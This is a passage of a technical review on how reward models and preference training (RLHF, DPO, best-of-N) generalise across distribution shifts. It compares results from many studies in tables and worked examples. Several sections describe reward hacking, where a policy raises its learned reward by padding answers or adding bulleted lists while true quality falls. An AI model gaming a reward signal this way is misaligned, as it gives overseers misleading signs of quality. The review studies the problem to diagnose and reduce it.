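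Lin and colleagues explain that the reward model only approximates human judgement, and PPO keeps optimising this approximation even where it is wrong. This leads to over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls.

For example, annotators may have preferred summaries that mentioned both the lease and the missed rent, and these summaries were usually longer. A reward model can fit such choices partly by giving longer text higher scores. The numbers below are invented.

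| Stage of training | Length (words) | Average reward | People who prefer it to the SFT summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 20 | 1.0 | – |
| Early PPO | 30 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Later PPO | 60 | 3.4 | 55% |
| Late PPO | 110 | 4.6 | 30% |

Lengthening a summary from 20 to 30 words adds useful facts, so the reward model's shortcut of favouring longer summaries matches people's preferences. By 110 words the summary is repeating itself, but the comparisons contained no summaries of that length, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that people dislike them.

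Best-of-N carries a similar risk, which grows with N. Suppose a reward model scores 1 in 100 of a model's outputs far too highly. A set of 16 samples contains at least one of these outputs 15% of the time, and a set of 256 does 92% of the time. Best-of-N picks such an output whenever there is one, so an error that hardly affects average accuracy can determine the final output.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a recipe for training reasoning models, reports results with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the resulting model had the highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests.

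### Translated and scrambled summaries

In their 2023 translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues used a small DeBERTa-based reward model whose training data included OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table averages the results for French, Spanish and German.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
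| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by almost 7. Translation errors may explain some of the larger drop, because a mistranslated phrase changes more of a short summary than of a long post and could remove the detail that made one summary better.

The last column measures whether the reward model's confidence is justified. Its confidence in a choice is the Bradley–Terry probability of the output with the higher score. LeVine and colleagues sort the choices into ten bins by confidence and calculate

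$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here B_m is the set of choices in bin m, N is the total number of choices, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in the bin. If a bin has 100 pairs and the model's average confidence is 80% but it gets only 65 right, that bin has a gap of 15 points. The reward model was poorly calibrated even on English text, and its calibration was worse on translated summaries because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence.

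The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. The reward model was again overconfident on lightly scrambled summaries. On heavily scrambled ones, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on normal text. The researchers caution that the original preference labels may no longer hold for scrambled text, and that random edits do not represent any real shift.

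Even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which they interpret as insensitivity to unfamiliar prompts. But a reward model that can rank summaries without a readable post must rely heavily on how the summaries are written. Such a model may transfer easily to new posts and still miss factual errors, such as a summary that says a flatmate owes three months' rent instead of two.

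LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, using the quantity −log(e^{r₁} + e^{r₂}), which is higher when both scores are low. It ranked a translated example as less familiar than an English one 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% when the posts were, while chance would give 50%. One possible reason for this weak result is that adding 10 to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but lowers this quantity by 10.

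The study used one reward model and one task. Kirk and colleagues' larger reward model scored only about 4 points lower on news summaries than on Reddit summaries, a shift that changed both the prompts and the responses.

### A separate reward model against DPO's implicit reward

Developers who need labels for new data could use DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of score are equally accurate. They used three base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets:

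- Arena has 22,000 conversations in which people chose between two chatbots.
- HH-RLHF has 115,000 human choices between an assistant's replies.
- UltraFeedback has 340,000 comparisons, labelled by GPT-4.

For each combination, they trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on the same comparisons. They then tested both on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which mix prompt shift with response shift. The table shows accuracies averaged over the three training datasets.

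| Base model | Separate, in-distribution | Separate, out-of-distribution | Implicit, in-distribution | Implicit, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 67.5 | 78.8 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 67.3 | 77.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 76.6 | 66.3 | 76.7 | 63.5 |

The two were equally good on familiar data, where the separate model won 52% of the comparisons between them, but it won over 90% on unfamiliar data.

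The paper's abstract reports "a mean drop in accuracy of 3%" and a maximum drop of 7% for the implicit reward. The 3% matches the average difference between the implicit reward and the separate model on unfamiliar data, which is 2.8 points. The 7% seems to be the largest such difference, but the detailed results for these datasets show none above 5 points. The 7% figure may come from a result that the paper plots without giving the number. Readers could mistake both figures for the fall in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar data, which is about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the separate model.

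Three base models, three training datasets and three random seeds make 27 runs, and 52% is 14 out of 27. The figure of over 90% therefore appears to count each run once, with its accuracy averaged over the five unfamiliar datasets, but the separate model's lead is less consistent on individual datasets. With Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was more accurate on 4 of the 15 combinations of training and test data, including training on Arena and testing on UltraFeedback.

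Nor is the whole 10-point fall a cost of distribution shift, because some datasets are simply harder to predict. Keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data gives a better estimate. These are the accuracies of the separate model built on Gemma-2B:

| Test data | Trained on Arena | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 54.2 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
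| UltraFeedback | 66.2 | 63.9 | 77.7 |

On Arena conversations, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena, perhaps because UltraFeedback provided 15 times as much data. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on Arena was only slightly better than guessing. So the drop in performance from a shift depends heavily on the pair of datasets, and an average over five datasets hides this. The HH-RLHF annotators may also have had different preferences from Arena's users, in which case part of the drop comes from a preference shift.

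Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B with only the prompts changed (from Reddit to news) and with only the responses changed (new answers from Llama 3). The separate model was more accurate in both tests.

Finally, they used *iterative DPO* to test whether the difference in accuracy affects a trained model. They started with a Gemma-2B model trained by DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt in a new set, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

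| Source of the scores | Before DPO | After first DPO | Extra round 1 | Extra round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The extra rounds added 3.8 points with the separate model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. In both cases, nearly all the extra gain came in the first round. A difference of a few points in accuracy therefore seems to matter in practice, though this test covers one small model and the paper gives no margin of error.

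### The same plans by a different author

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a much larger effect of response shift on DPO. The task was to write a plan for an everyday activity, such as seeing a film. In the training pairs, a person had written one plan and Google's PaLM 2-L the other, and an AI judge chose the better one. DPO's implicit reward predicted the judge's choices with 94.0% accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 61.6% when GPT-4 wrote the plans in place of the person, and to 66.3% when GPT-3.5 did.

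An accuracy of 94% is unusually high for preference data. The model may have learned to tell human plans from PaLM plans, which would work well if the judge usually preferred one author over the other. It would fail when neither plan came from a person. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it illustrates a risk for any preference dataset in which the winners and losers tend to come from different authors.

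### Searching for disagreements

Most downloadable reward models come with benchmark scores, but a fixed, public test may resemble their training data. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead choose new test cases by searching for answers on which reward models disagree.

They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six public benchmarks, after a language model had rewritten the prompts to make them harder and more varied. Five language models, sampled from a pool of 20, answered each prompt. Ten reward models scored all the answers, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they then looked for the pairs of answers with the largest value of

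$$\Big|\,\big[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)\big]\,\Big|$$

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores and a₁ and a₂ are two answers to the same prompt. If A scores them 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.8, the value is |0.6 − (−0.4)|, or 1.0. Ten such pairs for each of the 45 pairings of reward models make 450 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better. On a sample of 200 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

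The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its cases, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 24.9%. These figures cover only cases where two reward models strongly disagreed, so they are not ordinary accuracies. In each case one model has to be right and the other wrong, so agreement across all ten models must average about 50% (it was 49.9%). A score of 24.9% means that the model was usually the one in error in these disagreements, but it may still be accurate on the many pairs where the models agree.

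The model in last place has the highest score on *RewardBench 2*, where a reward model must usually find the one correct answer among four. The table compares five reward models on both tests and on a third, RMGAP. A dash means the model is not in RMGAP's main comparison.

| Reward model | *RewardBench 2* | Agreement on disputed pairs | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9 | 68.0 |
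| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6 | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1 | 64.7 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well the V2 model generalises. Its ranking was stable over five repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain its low score. The rescaling might explain it, because a single extreme score squeezes the rest of a model's scores close together, and the search then selects mainly the pairs about which the competing model is most confident. Luo and colleagues also do not establish how much the test prompts differ from each model's training data, so the low score may not come from a distribution shift.

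They also trained a reward model further on 4,500 of the disputed pairs and report that its *RewardBench 2* score rose 3.1 points, from 56.8% to 59.9%. But their scores for the six parts of the benchmark average 58.0% after training, a gain of only 1.2 points.

### Different prompts, different best answers

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its choice of response when the prompt asks for something different. Language models wrote four answers to each question in very different styles, varying qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Models then wrote a new prompt for each answer, so that each answer was the best of the four for its own prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers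 and their prompts.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. It would judge exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the best of the four exactly a quarter of the time. Among the 24 systems tested, the highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing from four. The leading models use the prompt, but not reliably. This fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that scrambling the prompt made surprisingly little difference.

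Zhou and Li also find that a separate reward model scores higher than an implicit one. On pairs, a Tülu 3 model trained as a reward model scored 62.7%, while one trained with DPO scored 55.4%. RMGAP calls this ability generalisation, but it varies what the prompt requests and does not control how far the test differs from the training data. Language models wrote all the answers and the final prompts, so real users' requests might produce a different ranking.

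### Reward models that reason first

The reward models in the tests above mostly output only a number. A *generative reward model* writes its judgement as text, and many now write out their reasoning before choosing. Researchers hope that making a model compare the content of two answers will make it depend less on length and formatting, and so cope better with unfamiliar outputs.

Benchmark results partly support this. According to *Think Twice* (2025), reward models that output a number did well on the original RewardBench but fell behind reasoning models on RM-Bench and RMB. Small reasoning models, however, did worse than even the weaker number-only models. In RMGAP, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ranked the four answers in text and had almost the same accuracy as the best number-only model, which had 8 billion. But the larger model gave the same ranking for three wordings of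 the same request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller one.

A reasoning model with good accuracy can still be over-optimised. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B as reward models. The two scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability.

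To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the reward models' written reasons for their choices. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply has a bulleted list. They call this *spurious correctness* and measure the share of correct choices whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. A policy can exploit such a reward model by adding more lists.

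| Reward model | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 88.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on correct choices | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 |

The third row shows that training Qwen3-14B on preference labels alone made it slightly more accurate but worsened its reasons. In the last row, the model earned a reward only if both its choice and its reason were right. Lai and colleagues report that reward models trained this way also produced better policies than those trained on choices alone.

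A model's written reasons are imperfect evidence of how it chose, since it can choose on one basis and explain itself on another. Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them, so the measure may favour models that explain things as Gemini does. DeepSeek-V3.2 made more spurious judgements with reasoning than without on all three benchmarks, although the researchers write that models with a reasoning mode make fewer.

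None of these studies repeats Lin and colleagues' design, in which every reward model is trained on the same comparisons and tested on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They show that reasoning models can do well on hard benchmarks, but not that reasoning reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar data. Other researchers have tried to make reward models that output only a number more robust by adding a second training objective. For example, *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the reward model to write text while it learns to score it.

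### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

Benchmark accuracy is more useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N than for RLHF. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but describes them only as a helpful signal for PPO. In RLHF, performance could also fall significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a particular policy.

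In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s experiments, reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard. Weaknesses of individual reward models, such as a preference for longer responses, mattered more. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of the 7-billion-parameter one raised the score on a mathematics competition by about 3% but changed coding scores by less than 1%.

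*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations between benchmark scores and results in use. A correlation of 1 means both rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 |
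| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark has the highest correlations, but they are still low. The exact values are all multiples of 1/35, as a comparison of six reward models would produce. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

A model whose implicit reward judges responses most accurately can still write poor responses. In the experiments with everyday plans, conservative DPO had the best average accuracy across the three sources of plans. This variant of DPO trains the model to match how strongly the judge preferred the winner, such as 70% to 30%, instead of always widening the gap between winner and loser. Yet its own plans beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to a mismatch between judging responses and writing them. Conservative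 DPO reproduces the distribution of the data accurately, so the model writes mediocre outputs if those are the most common kind in the data.

The main difficulty with a separate reward model is that benchmark pairs are a fixed sample, while a policy in training moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Two reward models can make equally many errors on the sample, but one may have an error that the policy can easily exploit. To check for this, a developer needs outputs from the policy itself, and can save the policy at several points during training and ask people to compare its outputs with those of the SFT model. If the reward keeps rising while people's preference for the new outputs falls, the reward model is no longer reliable for that policy, even if its benchmark score is high.

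## Why does feedback training transfer in some cases and fail in others?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain the mixed results so far. The four below can operate together, but they lead to different predictions about transfer to a new domain.

| Proposed explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Judging outputs is easier to learn than writing them | Methods with a separate reward model do better than methods that train directly on examples or pairs |
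| Online training corrects the model on its own outputs | Online methods do better than offline ones, even without a KL penalty |
| The KL penalty keeps the model near a reference that already handles other domains | Models that stay closer to the reference lose less |
| Comparisons reward whatever separates winners from losers | Gains carry over only where the same features make an output better |

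Few experiments test these predictions on a new domain. Most test them on new outputs for familiar prompts, or measure whether the model keeps its old abilities.

### Judging and writing

A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons it is trained on, so its scores can lose some of that information but can't add to it. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions there is no reason to train a separate reward model. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, and every training step finds the exact optimum, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same model.

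In practice, the researchers found a large difference between offline and online training. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The offline version used ordinary DPO. The online version used iterative DPO, with 25 new summaries of each post and a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

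Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model has an easier task than a model that writes text. Judging a summary of the post about the flatmate may only require checking for the missed rent, the shared lease and the question about the landlord, whereas writing one requires getting the probability of every next word right. If a simple reward function fits the comparisons, a reward model can learn it from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward function.

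The evidence comes from three scoring models trained on the same comparisons. The first was a separate reward model that gave each summary a single score, the second added up the log probabilities of the summary's tokens, and the third used DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model. The first was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the third was the least. Their order was the same when choosing the best of N summaries generated by the SFT or DPO model. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well at best-of-N as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries does not take much capacity.

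If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such tasks. In the first, writing two-word summaries, online training added only about one point. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A reward model could predict this score well only by memorising the references, and online training added nothing.

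Both results fit the prediction, but neither rules out a simpler explanation, which is that the reward model's scores may have been too inaccurate to be useful because ROUGE-L depends on a reference text that the model never receives. An inaccurate reward model would remove the benefit of online training, whatever the source of that benefit.

Swamy and colleagues' tests also involve only a response shift, because the posts always come from Reddit. The best evidence on a new domain still comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that a reward model trained on Reddit was nearly as accurate on news, while the SFT model's win rate fell sharply. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the separate reward model was already more accurate than the implicit reward on familiar comparisons, which could explain why it also did better on unfamiliar outputs. But Lin and colleagues found that the separate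 model did better on unfamiliar data even though the two were equally accurate on familiar data, so better accuracy on familiar data can't fully explain the difference.

Nor does a simple reward function necessarily transfer well. "Longer is better" is simpler than any good description of a summary.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Offline training can push a model towards outputs it would almost never have produced. Online training changes the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, so it may disturb the model's abilities in other domains less.

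The most careful test of this idea used rewards computed by a program, so it is only indirect evidence about preference feedback. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some versions learned by SFT on example answers, and others by GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one, and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and GRPO at the same score on the new task.

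They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, common sense and programming. The GRPO models' scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. The SFT models lost old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss of those abilities. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

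Unlike SFT, GRPO samples from the current model and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Source of the outputs | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| A fixed external set | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

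The study comes closest to preference training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Sampling from the current model protected old abilities, but learning from pairs did not. However, the pairs contrasted correct and incorrect answers, and no one had judged which answer was better in other respects.

A small example shows why the model's own samples might have this effect. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method X with probability 0.3 and by method Y with probability 0.2, and gives two wrong answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of X to Y, X ends at 0.6 and Y at 0.4, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.69. If the model instead imitates a textbook that always uses Y, the divergence is 1.61, although both models are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the simplest kind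 of reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence. The proof requires a finite set of outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, and a mathematically convenient family of policies.

This does not extend to an ordinary reward model, whose scores are graded. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises a graded score gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, however rare that output was at the start.

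The experiments also measured forgetting, which is different from transfer. If a model learns to summarise Reddit posts better and remains exactly as good at summarising news, it has forgotten nothing, but its gain retained is zero. Less forgetting can explain why a target score does not fall, but not why it rises.

Two further results make it doubtful that online sampling is inherently better than training on fixed examples. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in their online training, and the win rate barely changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SFT on the outputs of a GRPO-trained model, and it forgot as little as the GRPO model had. Fixed examples can therefore work just as well if they are close to what the model already does. This would help explain why online methods have no consistent advantage in Karouzos and colleagues' scores when the domain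 changes.

### Distance from the reference model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured only on prompts from the new task. They first trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of change in the weights or internal activations. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

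In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the distance itself matters. The researchers don't know why distance on one task predicts forgetting on another.

These results support the idea behind the KL penalty, which is to keep the model close to its starting point, but they don't show that the penalty itself is needed, because GRPO stayed close without it. DPO's loss includes the reference model and the weight β, but these limit drift from the starting model less than they appear to.

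Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, and the only training pair prefers a to b.

| | a | b | c | Ratio in the DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 0.39 |
| Second policy | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.905 | 14.4 | 1.82 |

The DPO loss depends on how much a has gained relative to b:

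$$\frac{0.9/0.5}{0.05/0.4} \;=\; \frac{0.09/0.5}{0.005/0.4} \;=\; 14.4$$

With β at 0.1, both policies have a loss of 0.569, so DPO gives no basis for choosing between them. The first is what the developers wanted. The second makes both judged responses less likely and puts 90% of its probability on c, which the data contain no information about.

A penalty computed on the model's own samples distinguishes the two policies, because the second policy produces c in nine out of ten samples, about nine times as often as the reference does. At the same β, the penalty lowers the second policy's reward by 0.18 points and the first's by 0.04.

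This does not guarantee that RLHF produces the first policy, because the reward model was trained on the same pair and its score for c is also an extrapolation. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, RLHF produces the first policy if the reward model scores c about halfway between a and b, and the second if it scores c 0.39 points above a. RLHF therefore depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, and the penalty limits the damage from a bad score. If reward models do generalise better than policies, the advantage would matter in scoring these responses.

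The example adapts one from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). There, the reference gives a and b probabilities of 0.5 each and never produces c, but DPO can still end with 90% of its probability on c. The ideal RLHF policy keeps c at zero because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. Xu, Fu and colleagues prove that every solution RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some DPO solutions. In an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

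Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this argument allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that judges never contradict themselves. They prove a similar result without either assumption. Suppose the learned reward is accurate, on average, for responses that the reference model tends to write. DPO is then guaranteed to produce a good policy only if the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for responses from policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute score that the reward model can give.

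The guarantee for RLHF is loose. With R′ at 1 and β at 0.05, the limit is 40, which allows far more movement than either policy shows in the example. The proof also assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, so it covers the shift in responses that training causes, but not a change in prompts from Reddit posts to news.

Song and colleagues then added the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the usual pairs but also samples new outputs from the current model to compute the KL penalty. These samples need no labels. They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters. The divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO, while the win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

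In a second experiment, which was closer to a test on new data, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

HyPO prevented the drop in MT-Bench score seen with DPO and improved more than DPO on AlpacaEval, as the explanation predicts. It barely reduced the small drop in mathematics. The researchers give no error ranges for these scores.

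The penalty cannot fully explain why feedback training transfers in some cases and not others. Swamy and colleagues used the same regularisation in their online and offline versions and still found a difference of 10 to 12 points. They also point out that adding this penalty to DPO does not make it perform as well as fully online methods. Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier penalty generally lowered win rates. An infinitely heavy penalty would leave the reference model unchanged, with no gain or loss in any domain.

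### Whatever separates winners from losers

When a model can fit its training pairs in several ways, whether the training transfers depends on which pattern the model applies to new outputs.

Song and colleagues describe a setting in which three responses share two features. In numbers, the vague response is (1, 0), the middling one is (½, ½) and the detailed one is (0, 1). The policy has one weight for each feature, and a response becomes more likely as the weighted sum of its features rises. At first, both weights are 1 and each response has a probability of one third. Suppose the only training pair prefers the middling response to the vague one. DPO lowers the first weight and raises the second. When the weights reach 0 and 2, the probabilities are:

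| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Middling (preferred) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Detailed (never judged) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The preferred response has become less likely, and the most likely response is now one that nobody judged. The same pair supports two conclusions about this behaviour, which looked like a fault in the earlier example. If the second feature is "contains the facts the reader needs", the model has generalised successfully, but if it is "is long", the model has learned to pad its answers.

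Several earlier results fit this account. For example, part of the 2020 gain on news came from length, and models trained on engineers' answers treated cooking as physics.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) took 50 problems in mathematics and logic and generated two correct answers to each. One answer was direct. In the other, the model backtracked, questioning its own steps and going back to correct them. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between the answers as a human annotator would, using either the labelling instructions from the InstructGPT paper or a very short instruction. With either instruction, it preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

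On these problems the preference is reasonable, since both answers are right and one is shorter. But a model trained on such choices might check its work less, which would hurt its performance more on harder problems. This is an inference, because the annotator was a language model and the researchers did not train a policy on its choices.

Style can't explain all transfer, because at least half of the 2020 gain on news remained after the correction for length. The style explanation is also weak because almost any result can fit it after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would need to name the stylistic feature in advance. For example, they could train one model on pairs of equal length and another on pairs in which the winner is usually longer, then compare how much of each gain carries over to a domain where readers want short answers.

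### Proofs about noisy labels

Real preference data contain many mistakes, and a natural worry is that these mistakes prevent a model from generalising. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a limit on the harm for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The labels are correct except that each has a probability ε of being flipped. The *risk* is the share of new pairs that the trained model's implicit reward puts in the wrong order. With high probability,

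$$\text{risk} \;\le\; c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{if}\quad \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of a prompt, c is a constant, and γ measures how tightly similar prompts cluster in that representation. The O stands for a term of the given size, up to a constant factor. This term shrinks as N grows, so a large dataset can tolerate nearly half of its labels being wrong.

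The bound depends heavily on the clustering. With 512 dimensions and a γ of 2, the exponential is almost zero. With a γ of 1/8, it is 0.47, and the bound is of little use because random guessing already gives a risk of 0.5.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Prompts form two well-separated clusters, one for each correct answer, and each answer is a single token. Mistakes are independent, and training stops after a limited number of steps. Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy was more robust to this noise for a behaviour whose two clusters were far apart than for one whose clusters were closer together, as the theory predicts.

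The bound does not cover a change of distribution, because the new pairs come from the same clusters as the training pairs. In another domain, the clusters could lie in different directions, and the learned boundary could put most pairs in the wrong order even if every training label was correct. Random label flips also differ from a preference shift, which changes labels in a consistent way.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

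Zhao and colleagues ask the opposite question: what remains unknown even with unlimited, error-free comparisons? Suppose a model can answer by a quick method or a careful one. It faces three kinds of question that it cannot tell apart in advance, so it has to use the same method for all of them. These are invented scores for the quality of its answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
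|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Quick method, if it fails on question 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Quick method, if it nearly succeeds on question 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 2.85 |

The quick method beats the careful one on questions 1 and 2 and loses on question 3, whether it fails question 3 or nearly succeeds. The careful method is better overall if the quick one fails question 3, but worse if it nearly succeeds. The comparisons record which answer won but not by how much, so no training algorithm can determine the better method from them alone.

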